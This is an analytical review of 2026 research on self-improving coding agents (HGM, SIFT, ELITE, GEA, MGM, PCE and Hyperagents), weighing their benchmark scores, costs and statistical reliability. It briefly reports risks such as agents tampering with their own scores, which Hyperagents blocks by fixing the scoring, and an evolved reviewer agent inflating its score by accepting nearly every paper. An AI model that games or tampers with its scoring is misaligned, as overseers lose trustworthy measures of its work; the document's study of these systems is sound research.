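Separating the creation of agents from their testing also lets HGM keep many processors busy. Each processor creates or tests one agent, then immediately starts another step using the results available by then. A run begins by creating five children of the initial agent at the same time, so that the first tests don't concentrate on whichever child is ready first.

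Running tasks in parallel also causes HGM to overrate new agents at first, because easy tasks usually finish sooner. Suppose an agent starts ten tasks at once, solves five easy ones within five minutes, and spends 40 minutes failing the other five. For 35 minutes its record is five out of five, and HGM will favour it for more tests and as a parent. The bias fades by the time an agent has about 50 results, but the average agent in an 800-attempt run gets only about 15. A search could avoid the problem by waiting for a whole group of tasks to finish before counting any of them, but it would run somewhat slower.

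Wang and colleagues measured the processor time that each method needed for 800 task attempts:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| HGM | 517 CPU-hours | 347 CPU-hours |
| DGM | 1,231 CPU-hours | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| SICA | Did not finish | 572 CPU-hours |

HGM used less than half as many CPU-hours as the DGM on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot. Both ran the full 800 tests, so the saving didn't come from running fewer. Wang and colleagues expected running work in parallel to save time, and the figures are for allocated time, which presumably includes time processors spent waiting for slow tests. But waiting is unlikely to explain the whole gap on Polyglot, because SICA, like the DGM, finishes testing each agent before it makes the next, and it used only a quarter as many CPU-hours as the DGM. CPU-hours also leave out model fees, which were the main expense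 in the original DGM run.

### Comparing code before testing it

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) criticizes HGM for drawing each agent's tasks at random, because an agent that gets easy tasks will score well by chance. For the agent in the earlier example, which averages 40%, the score on 15 randomly drawn tasks would have a standard deviation of 12.6 points. If every agent attempted the same 15 tasks, and those tasks had the same mix of certain and uncertain ones, the standard deviation would be 7.1 points. The disadvantage of a fixed set is that the search may find agents that suit those particular tasks.

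Their own system, SIFT, uses a fixed set of 50 Polyglot exercises, but it doesn't wait for the results before continuing the search. After a new child passes a four-task check, a language model compares its code with that of up to ten strong agents, one pair at a time, and picks the better agent in each pair. This judge never sees the tasks or any results. SIFT then turns all the wins and losses into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each agent a strength θ:

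probability that i beats j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. The model can therefore rank two agents that the judge never compared, as long as a chain of comparisons through other agents links them.

The ranking affects which agent SIFT tests next and which it modifies next. Each agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its rank with the judge, its rank on the 50 exercises, and how often SIFT has already chosen it. Until SIFT tests an agent, it assigns that agent its parent's score.

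Fu and colleagues put the cost of one comparison at 4.4 cents, so ten cost 44 cents. Testing an agent on the 50 exercises with o3-mini costs $6. The comparisons also take about a sixtieth of the processor time. Starting from the DGM's base agent, SIFT made 30 children and reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark for $150 and 42 CPU-hours. Three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the DGM's 30.7%.

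The judge may not be the main reason for this result. Fu and colleagues' prices imply that between 13 and 22 of the 30 children took the full 50-exercise test, so the judge changed the order of testing but did not replace most of it. The models were also different, with GPT-5 mini editing the code in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available, and the much newer GPT-5.4 acting as the judge.

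The SIFT paper also compares SIFT with HGM, using the same Qwen models for editing and testing. SIFT scored 31.1% using 224 CPU-hours, and HGM scored 30.5% using 347. The scores seem to come from different sets of exercises, since 31.1% is 70 out of 225, while 30.5% fits 18 out of 59 but no whole number out of 225. The comparison therefore supports the claim that SIFT uses less compute more strongly than the claim that it scores higher.

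### ELITE: evolving agents without task results

Ren and colleagues went further in November 2026 with ELITE, their single-lineage method, which uses no benchmark results during the search. It runs for ten rounds, and each round works like this:

1. A language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then writes seven proposals. Each one describes a weakness, a way to fix it, and the conditions that the finished work must meet.
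2. The agent carries out each proposal on a separate copy of itself, which produces seven children.
3. Fixed scripts reject any child that contains no changes, does not compile, cannot load its tools, or alters files outside the permitted ones.
4. The agent reads a summary of the remaining children, picks one to three, and studies their full code changes. It then writes a new version of the original parent that combines the best compatible changes.
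5. Stricter scripts run the new version through a few prepared scenarios. If it fails, the parent stays in place for the next round.

In step 4, the agent looks for changes that work well together. It leaves out any that duplicate or conflict with one another, are unfinished, or add needless complexity. In one round, for example, one child made the shell tool report a command's exit code, the number that shows whether the command failed. Another child made the tool read output continuously, so long output no longer stalled it. Ren and colleagues tried both versions on a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed with code 7. The first child's tool timed out, and the second child's tool returned every line but not the exit code. The combined version returned all the lines and the exit code.

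Combining changes can also fix flaws in them. One child added an editor feature that replaced the closest match when it could not find the exact text. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, the editor replaced `timeout_ms`. The combined version accepted an inexact match only if the sole difference was spaces at the ends of lines.

A careful reader can find faults like these in the code, but it is much harder to tell whether a language model will use a new feature well, so ELITE can accept a change that lowers the agent's score. The fixed scripts also make mistakes. In one run they rejected seven of 48 children, six of them wrongly. Only five of that run's ten rounds changed the current agent.

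### ELITE against the DGM and HGM

Ren and colleagues ran each method three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same starting agent. The DGM and HGM used results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. None of the methods used the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks or the 50 Polyglot exercises until the searches had finished. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

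| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 63.3% ± 1.2 | 62.7% ± 1.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% ± 1.7 | 65.3% ± 3.1 | 64.7% ± 1.2 |
| ELITE | 85.6% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.2 | 69.3% ± 2.3 |

On Pro, ELITE solved one or two fewer tasks than the DGM and HGM. This comparison favours the DGM and HGM because they chose their final agents by their results on the same 60 tasks, which were new to ELITE. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE's worst run beat the best run of either of the other methods.

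The DGM and HGM gained over 26 points on Pro and almost nothing elsewhere. General improvements to the code could have produced most of the Pro gain, since ELITE gained 25.6 points on Pro without using any Pro results. The starting agent may have had weaknesses that mattered much more on Pro tasks than on the others. Fitting agents to the test is a better explanation for why the DGM and HGM missed the smaller gains that ELITE made on Verified and Polyglot than for their gains on Pro.

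Scores also vary little between runs. For random samples of this size, the formula for chance variation gives standard deviations of about four to seven points, but the observed ones range from 1.0 to 3.1. Such a small spread is expected if agents solve most tasks in a fixed set either every time or never. It makes the ranking on these tasks fairly reliable, although three runs give only a rough measure of spread. It does not make the 50 Verified tasks, which are the Django and Sphinx tasks from the DGM's second stage, more representative.

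The costs differ far more than the scores:

| Method | Task attempts during the search | Tokens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 810 | 2,900 million | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 800 | 2,100 million | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 | $8 |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. The hours depend partly on how many parallel workers Ren and colleagues gave each method. HGM had 20 and ELITE had eight, while the DGM had eight for testing but only one for self-modification. The token and dollar figures are a better guide, and ELITE has the lowest of both. Someone using ELITE would probably still want to test the final agent, but testing it on 60 tasks would take less than a tenth of the attempts in a DGM search.

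These runs are also a second comparison of HGM and the DGM. The hourly rates in Ren and colleagues' report imply that HGM made about 59 self-modification attempts and the DGM about 25, with nearly the same number of tests. HGM's total is close to the 55 agents that its formula allows. Despite the extra agents, HGM led by an average of only one task on Pro, so its advantage in time and money is clearer than in quality.

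With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on Pro, averaging 45.6% compared with 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for HGM. It again scored highest on Verified and Polyglot, though the DGM and HGM had only one run each. The DGM's search cost $125, HGM's $90 and ELITE's $20.

### What do the tests add?

Ren and colleagues also replaced the combining step with three ways of picking a single child from the seven. This gives a more direct measure of what testing contributes:

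| How ELITE gets its next agent | Task attempts per round | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine compatible changes | 0 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| A model picks one child | 0 | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| A model compares pairs, as in SIFT | 0 | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Test every child on 30 Pro tasks | 210 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

Only the first row is an average of three runs. The last row is the best-of-seven search from the earlier comparison with the DGM. Testing gave the highest score on Pro, four tasks ahead of the pairwise judge, but some of that lead may come from choosing children on the same tasks used for the final score. On the other two benchmarks, testing gave no advantage over combining changes.

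The judge's Polyglot score of 46.0% illustrates the risk of relying on code alone. The agent that the judge selected did well on both SWE-bench sets but solved only 23 of the 50 Polyglot exercises, compared with 32 for the starting agent. One run is too few to tell how often this happens, but a small test on several kinds of task would probably have revealed the drop and cost far less than testing every child.

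Reading the code may also work best when the starting agent has obvious faults. In the main experiment, the agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and its editor could not show anything beyond the first 10,000 characters. Ren and colleagues therefore tried ELITE on mini-SWE-agent, a well-established human-written agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten rounds, its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. The gains were seven, four and three tasks in a single run. They suggest that ELITE can improve a competent agent too, but only repeated runs would show by how much.

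## What evidence should guide each rewrite?

By the end of its SWE-bench run, the DGM had made nearly 3,000 task attempts, but each rewrite drew on the record of only one failed attempt by the parent. HGM chooses parents differently but also works from one failure at a time. A single failure is weak evidence of whether the cause was a recurring fault in the scaffold or an accident, such as the model misreading a sentence in the issue. Several systems published in 2026 therefore let the agent compare records of multiple attempts before it rewrites itself.

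### Group-Evolving Agents

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe a system (GEA) that selects two parents at a time and lets each learn from both. Like the DGM, it keeps an archive, but it ranks the agents by this formula and takes the top two:

ranking score = success rate × √novelty

To measure novelty, GEA records which tasks each agent solved as a row of ones and zeros. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their rows. It is 0 if they solved exactly the same tasks and 1 if they solved no tasks in common. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it.

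An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.20 scores 0.18, so it ranks above one that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.10, which scores 0.16. Unlike the DGM's "novelty bonus", this formula compares agents with one another, but it also rewards an agent for failing tasks that the others solve. If four agents in an archive solve the same 30 tasks and a fifth solves only 15 of those, all five get the same ranking score, even though the fifth solves nothing that the others don't.

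Each parent adds four things to a shared pool:

- the changes that earlier rewrites made to its scaffold
- its patch for one randomly chosen task that it failed
- the log of that attempt
- the test results

Both parents receive the whole pool. The model o1 analyses it and writes a separate plan for each parent. Each parent then edits a copy of its own code to produce one child.

The two failures usually involve different agents and different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the agent or the task caused a difference between the logs. The other parent's code changes may be more useful because they contain ready-made ideas to copy.

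### GEA against the DGM

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM. Each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. Both started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the switch may account for some of the improvement over the starting scores. A full run of either method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

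| Benchmark | Starting agent | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The two final SWE-bench scores probably come from different sets of tasks. Agents were first tested on up to 60 tasks, and the best two were then tested on all 500. Of those two totals, GEA's 71.0% fits only 500 (355 tasks solved), and the DGM's 56.7% fits only 60 (34 solved). If those are the right totals, luck in testing would typically move the 14-point gap by about seven points. On Polyglot, the scores fit 53 and 41 tasks out of 60, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck in testing. Weng and colleagues report no repeated searches on either benchmark.

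GEA also differs from the DGM in two ways, because it selects parents by a new formula and shares their records. No control run separates the effects of these changes, but an analysis of the agents' tools gives some support to sharing. Weng and colleagues identified nine useful tool features that appeared during the searches. GEA's best agent had eight of them and the DGM's best agent had five. The DGM's search had also found the other four, but on branches that did not lead to its best agent.

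The GEA paper also reports that 17 earlier agents contributed to GEA's best agent, compared with nine for the DGM's. This is weaker evidence, since a system that gives each child the records of two parents will naturally have more contributors.

Another experiment tested how quickly GEA could repair an agent after bugs were deliberately introduced into its scaffold. In five trials, GEA took an average of 1.4 rounds, while the same agent working alone needed five. GEA had paired the broken agent with a healthy one, so the broken agent's code could be compared with a working example. In an ordinary search, an archive would reduce the need for such repairs, because the search could continue from the healthy agent.

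### Three kinds of rewrite

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, makes more controlled comparisons. It holds either the agent or the task constant. The name refers to Gregor Mendel, who studied inheritance through controlled crosses. MGM inherits HGM's rules for choosing parents and deciding when to test, but it has three kinds of rewrite:

| Kind of rewrite | What the agent reads | Weight |
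|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | Its record on one task that it failed | 0.10 |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its records on two tasks, at least one of which it failed | 0.45 |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Its record and another lineage's record on the same task, which at least one of them failed | 0.45 |

MGM picks at random from the kinds of evidence for which it has suitable records, in proportion to these weights. Early in a run, it may have only single failures. Once all three kinds are available, one rewrite in ten relies on a single failure. "Reaction norm" is a biological term for how the same genes produce different results in different environments.

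In hybridization, the agent that failed the task reads both agents' records, works out what the other agent did better, and writes its own version of that behaviour rather than splicing in the other agent's code. If both agents failed, MGM rewrites the one from the higher-scoring lineage.

As a result, MGM does not always rewrite the agent that HGM's rule selects. If the rule selects a strong agent that solved the shared task, MGM uses it as the example and rewrites the agent that failed the task. Comparisons between MGM and HGM therefore test a change in which agents get rewritten as well as in the evidence that guides each rewrite.

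### How a comparison narrows the possible causes

In an invented example, an agent fails a Django task that requires it to find the right file, read a long file, change one passage, run the tests and check its final patch. The fault is in how it runs the tests, but the failure alone doesn't show which of the five steps went wrong.

| Evidence | Possible causes | Chance that a random guess is right |
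|---|---|---|
| The failure alone | All five steps | 1 in 5 |
| A second failure by the same agent, on a task that shares only two of the steps | Running the tests, checking the patch | 1 in 2 |
| A success on the same task by another agent, which differed only in how it read files and ran tests | Reading a long file, running the tests | 1 in 2 |

Comparing the two tasks helps only if both failures have the same cause. Suppose the second task did not involve running tests, and the agent failed it because it could not install a package. If the two tasks had only the patch check in common, the comparison would lead the agent to suspect that check even though it works correctly, and the agent would have done better to consider the first failure alone.

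### The additive model

Liu and colleagues make the same argument mathematically. They treat a scaffold as a list of L features, each either right or wrong. Every task depends on k of them, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. If d features are wrong, the chance of solving a random task is:

P(solve) = ((L − d) / L)^k

Their simulations use L = 100 and k = 5. An agent with 20 wrong features would solve about 33% of tasks, and one with 10 would solve about 59%.

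The chance that a rewrite fixes a fault is:

p = s × (share of the possible causes that are real faults)

Here s is the chance that the agent repairs a fault once it targets the right feature. If one fault caused a failure, a single record leaves five possible causes, so the chance of a fix is p = s/5. If two failures have that fault in common, they share an average of 1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1) features, or about 1.16. The chance of a fix is then at least 0.86s, more than four times as high. Hybridization also raises p if the successful record rules out at least one feature that did not cause the failure. The resulting proposition is that both kinds of comparison give a strictly higher chance of fixing a fault than a single failure does.

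Liu and colleagues list four assumptions behind this result:

- Few faults cause each failure.
- The failures compared across tasks share a recurring fault.
- The other agent's record is informative.
- The model can make use of the comparison.

Together, these assumptions come close to presupposing the conclusion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may offer little or no advantage if the assumptions fail, but the package example shows that a comparison can also mislead.

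The model also leaves out the kind of landscape an archive is meant to handle. In the model, fixing a feature always brings the agent closer to the ideal scaffold and never makes any task harder, whereas real changes can interact. A tool that returns more output might help an agent that summarizes long conversations but cause an agent that doesn't to run out of context.

In the simulations, Liu and colleagues chose how much comparison would help, making rewrites based on comparison 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times as likely to fix a fault as other rewrites. MGM performed about as well as HGM when the ratio was 1, and beat both HGM and the DGM at every higher ratio. The simulations therefore test whether better diagnoses lead to better agents, but not whether comparing records leads to better diagnoses.

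### Favouring tasks that some agent has failed

MGM keeps a list of every task at least one agent has failed. When it tests an agent, it picks a task the agent has not tried, giving each listed task a weight of β and every other task a weight of 1. If β were 3, and 20 of an agent's 50 untried tasks were on the list, MGM would pick a listed task 67% of the time instead of 40%. This should expose more weaknesses and increase the number of tasks that different lineages have in common.

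However, β is listed as 1.0 for all the experiments, which makes the weights equal and turns the preference off, so the published results don't show whether the rule helps. Hybridization can work without the rule because agents often share tasks by chance. If two agents had attempted 35 and 15 random tasks from a set of 60, they would have about nine tasks in common.

A higher β would also give agents tested later in the run more of the difficult tasks, so they would look worse than equally good agents tested earlier. HGM's rule for choosing parents, which MGM inherits, would then favour the wrong lineages.

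### Results after 200 task attempts

Liu and colleagues ran MGM and HGM from the same starting agents with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each search made 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% (41 of 60) | 73.3% (44 of 60) | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
| Polyglot | 50.8% (30 of 59) | 77.9% (46 of 59) | 93.2% (55 of 59) |

The paper describes the Polyglot sample as 60 tasks, but the percentages fit 59.

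MGM's lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, tested one of their evolved agents five times on the same 60 tasks, and its scores ranged from 39 to 45. A three-task difference between two agents with one score each could easily be luck.

The nine-task lead on Polyglot is stronger evidence. MGM's agent also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. If it repeated its result on the 59 search tasks, it solved 155 of the other 166, or 93.4%, so its high score does not seem to depend on the search tasks.

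Luck in the search could explain part of the lead. With 200 attempts spread over 24 agents, the average agent got only about eight tests. HGM chose its final agent based on 14 results, while MGM's final agent had 35. HGM may have produced a better agent but not tested it enough to recognize it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few independent runs, it is uncertain how much results vary between runs.

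### What happens without each comparison?

Liu and colleagues also removed each kind of comparison in turn and repeated the Polyglot search:

| Version | Kinds of comparison | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full MGM | Across tasks and across lineages | 93.2% (55 of 59) |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | Across lineages | 79.7% (47 of 59) |
| Without hybridization | Across tasks | 74.6% (44 of 59) |
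| HGM | None | 77.9% (46 of 59) |

The researchers conclude that both comparisons matter and that hybridization matters more. But adding only one kind of comparison to HGM raised the score by one task or lowered it by two, depending on which kind was added, whereas adding both raised it by nine.

One explanation is that the two comparisons work best together. The lineage of MGM's best agent includes one hybridization followed by two reaction-norm mutations. The hybridization added an instruction to read the existing code and tests before writing anything, and the later rewrites expanded this into a full procedure for planning and testing. The other explanation is that the full version got lucky. When Yan and colleagues ran GEA three times on a 60-task Polyglot sample, its best agents solved 49, 51 and 54 tasks. That five-task spread is smaller than MGM's nine-task lead, but large enough to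 make the order of the other three versions meaningless.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and models

Liu and colleagues then tested the evolved scaffolds on other benchmarks and with other models, using 60 tasks for each test:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
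| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

On SWE-bench Pro, HGM's agent solved only two fewer tasks than the starting agent, so there is little evidence that its scaffold did harm. MGM's agent solved six more tasks than the starting agent on Pro and eight more on Multilingual. Either gain alone could be luck, but together they are reasonable evidence that some of what MGM learned from short exercises also helps on larger projects. With the DeepSeek models, MGM's lead over HGM was again only three or four tasks.

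MGM's advantage almost disappeared when Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized for coding, did the rewriting. SWE-bench scores rose from 33.3% to 40.0% under HGM and to 41.7% under MGM, so the two methods differed by only one task. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing records requires general reasoning, which this model is weaker at. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many ways, and one search with each is not enough to isolate the cause.

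### Evidence from every agent

Yan and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole population in October 2026. Their method, Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), collects every agent's record on the chosen task, including agents that did not qualify for the archive. A program counts the outcomes. A model then reads the records, writes an observation of up to 60 words and may list up to three source files worth checking. The diagnosing model receives this summary along with the parents' records.

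For one Django task, PCE had 17 records. Six agents had solved the task, ten had submitted no patch, and one had changed only tests. Reading just one of the failures would not have shown how common empty patches were. According to the summary, allowing more retries had not reliably prevented them. The next rewrite made the agent check for an empty patch and try to repair it before finishing.

PCE and GEA started from the same agents, chose parents in the same way and produced 20 children per run. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 60, that the best agent in each run solved:

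| Benchmark | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43, 41 | 45, 45 |
| Polyglot | 54, 51, 49 | 60, 59, 60 |

The difference on Polyglot is clear, and it also appeared on 165 exercises outside the search, where PCE's agent solved 160 and GEA's solved 149. On 140 other SWE-bench tasks, PCE's agent solved 102 and GEA's solved 98. PCE also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mostly because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps. But PCE needs many agents to attempt the same tasks. Its main SWE-bench run included 1,200 attempts, six times as many as MGM's.

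### Raw records or a summary?

More evidence also means more text for a model to read. Yan and colleagues varied what the diagnosing model received in addition to the parents' records on Polyglot:

| Additional evidence | Tasks solved by the best agent, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None (GEA, three runs) | 49 to 54 |
| A summary of the parents' records | 55 |
| A separate summary of each agent's record | 56 |
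| Counts of outcomes across all agents | 59 |
| One observation about all agents | 59 |
| Counts and observation | 60 |
| Counts, observation and source files (PCE, three runs) | 59 to 60 |

Although the variants between GEA and PCE were each run only once, all six runs that used counts or observations covering the whole population beat all five that did not. Simple counts worked almost as well as the full analysis, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing how common a failure is.

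In a smaller test, they replaced the second parent's record with the raw records of three other agents that had failed the same task. In the two cases they tried, this changed the kind of fix the model proposed in at most one of five attempts. The short summary changed the usual kind of fix in one of three cases and some of the proposals in another. Reading several raw failures may therefore be less useful than MGM's design implies, although MGM explicitly prompts for a comparison and often includes a success.

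Two other experiments from October 2026 looked at the history of earlier changes. *EMHO* (2026) tested a system that improves scaffolds for agents acting in simulated or physical environments. The system scored 76.7% on a navigation task when it had both task records and the history of earlier versions, 70.0% without the records, and 66.7% without the history. Knowing which changes had already been tried seems to have helped at least as much as seeing how the agent behaved.

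The form of that history also affects results. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) compares a structured record of past experiments with the full, unorganized history. After eight candidates each, the scaffold found with the structured record scored 52.9% on test tasks, and the one found with the full history scored 41.3%. The gap was still 5.5 points when both searches had used the same number of tokens to propose changes. In an earlier experiment with ADAS-style designers, showing the designer every past design also lowered its results.

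ELITE relies on the agent's source code and a short history of changes, without any task records. Ren and colleagues compared it with the DGM and HGM, but not with GEA, MGM or PCE, so it is unclear whether reading the code can also compete with searches that compare many records.

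## Can the fixed parts of the search be rewritten too?

The DGM's agents can rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflow, but they cannot change the search around them. *Hyperagents*, a March 2026 paper revised in November, makes one fixed part of that search editable, the procedure that decides what each rewrite should change. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune co-wrote both this paper and the DGM paper.

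### An inventory of the fixed parts

DGM-H is the DGM extended with hyperagents.

| Part of the system | DGM | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes each improvement | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one preliminary experiment |
| Rule for admitting agents to the archive | Fixed | Fixed |
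| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's search process fixed because their computing budget was limited. The search is ordinary code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it, but they warn that finding a version that works as well could take exponentially more compute. Changes to the search are more expensive to test than changes to an agent. They could judge a new editing tool by testing one agent, but judging a new rule for choosing parents would require running a whole search under that rule, at about $22,000 on SWE-bench. Because luck affects every search, a fair comparison of two rules would need several runs of each.

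They kept the model fixed for a similar reason, since training one is expensive and would have made the system much more complex. *Hyperagents* prevents agents from changing how they are scored for different reasons, to stop them from tampering with their own scores and to keep runs comparable.

### Why coding is a special case

The DGM relies on the assumption that better coders are better at rewriting themselves, and *Hyperagents* uses poetry to show where this fails. If the benchmark scored poems, the system would need one part to write them and another to edit the code. A change that improved the poems would raise the agent's score, and the search would choose that agent as a parent more often. But the part that edits the code would be no better than before, so the agent would be no better at producing good children. An agent with a better code-editing part might write the same poems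 as its parent, and its score would not make the search more likely to choose it.

The diagnosis prompt that the DGM gives o1 is a second obstacle, because it is written for improving an agent's coding ability. People could write a new prompt for every subject. They could also build another program to improve the prompt, but that program would be fixed too, and improving it would take yet another program. Hyperagents avoid this regress by making the modifier part of the program it modifies.

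### One program with two parts

A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task solver and a modifier, which the paper calls the task agent and the meta agent. Both start out simple. The task solver sends the task to the model once and returns the reply. The modifier receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, the number of iterations left, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

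When the search picks a hyperagent as a parent, that agent's modifier edits a copy of the whole program. The child may have a new task solver, a new modifier, or both. The modifier decides what to read and what to change, without a separate model diagnosing a failure first. It can look through the code and results of every agent in the archive, whereas o1 was given one failed attempt by one agent.

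This removes the fixed diagnosis but only partly solves the poetry problem. The search still chooses parents by their task scores and their number of working children, so it never measures how good a modifier is. A better modifier can spread only by producing better task solvers, whose programs then carry copies of it.

### Results in coding and beyond

The researchers ran DGM-H five times on Polyglot, with the same models and the same 80 iterations as the original DGM:

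| | Search sample (50 tasks) | Full benchmark (225 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 14.0% → 38.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| DGM-H, median of five runs | 14.0% → 34.0% | 8.4% → 26.7% |

The DGM-H paper calls its system comparable to the DGM, which is fair for the size of the gains, but the DGM's final score was higher. With only five runs, the paper's 95% confidence intervals run from the lowest score to the highest. On the full benchmark that range was 23.1% to 28.0%, so every DGM-H run finished below the DGM's 30.7%. DGM-H also started with an editor that could replace a single passage, a feature the DGM had to develop during its search. Making the modifier editable therefore brought no visible benefit in coding, where the DGM's hand-written diagnosis already worked well.

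The next tests used the two tasks from the experiment without an archive: paper review, where the agent predicts a conference's decision, and robot reward design, where it writes a formula for training a simulated robot. During the search the robot's goal was to walk forward, but the final test asked for a formula that would raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

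| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM with a customized diagnosis prompt | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-H with its modifier fixed | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

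The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were badly formatted. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent could score about 0.5 by always answering "accept" in the right format. The more meaningful gain is therefore from roughly 0.5 to 0.710. The model may also have memorized some of the decisions, which were public, and the researchers say future work should control for this.

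In the robot test, the existing solution rewarded only height, which taught the robot to stand as tall as it could. Jumping gets the body higher, but the robot has to lower itself first, and that reward discourages lowering. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote reward formulas that produced jumping. The customized DGM's agents often wrote formulas that produced only standing, which is why their median score matches the existing solution's.

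DGM-H clearly beat the original DGM on both tasks, but the original used a prompt written for GitHub issues. When the researchers rewrote that prompt for tasks in general, the DGM closed most of the gap, and DGM-H's remaining lead was not statistically significant on either task. On this evidence, the main advantage of hyperagents is that nobody has to adapt the diagnosis by hand for each new subject.

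The comparison with a fixed-modifier version is stronger evidence for self-modification. That version had the same archive and could also change the task solver, but the starting modifier made every edit. It did significantly worse than DGM-H on both tasks, as did a version without an archive.

### Moving an improved modifier to a new task

If the modifiers had really become better at improving agents, they should also help on a subject they had never worked on. The researchers tested this by having agents grade solutions to olympiad-level math problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

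They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier DGM-H runs. To choose it, they calculated a growth score for every agent with at least three descendants:

growth score = average of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^(generations between them)

Suppose an agent scores 50%. One of its children scores 60% and has a child that scores 70%, while another child scores 45%. The three terms are 0.060, 0.072 and −0.030, and their average gives a growth score of 0.034. The formula favours agents that lead quickly to better ones, whatever their own scores. HGM's clade estimate has a similar purpose, but it uses the family's overall success rate instead of its improvement over the founder.

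To measure the effect, the researchers let each modifier produce 50 new task solvers and calculated:

imp@50 = test score of the best new task solver − test score of the starting one

A separate set of validation tasks determined which solver was best. The same modifier made all 50 edits without changing itself, so the measure reflects how well the modifier improves other code.

The starting modifier had a median imp@50 of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Agents transferred from the customized DGM runs also scored 0.0, but their instructions on what to change still came from a hand-written procedure, which may partly explain their failure.

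A transferred hyperagent also brings its old task solver with it, and this could have been the source of the gain. The revised paper includes a control for this. Each hyperagent is the product of a chain of code changes, so the researchers could undo the changes to one part and keep those to the other:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
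| Task solver only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Modifier only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Transferring the modifier alone gives essentially all the benefit. The worst run with it beat the best run with neither part by 42 points. If the transfer made no difference, the chance that all five runs with the modifier would outscore all five with neither part would be 1 in 252. This is much more direct evidence than the DGM paper offers that an agent can become better at improving agents.

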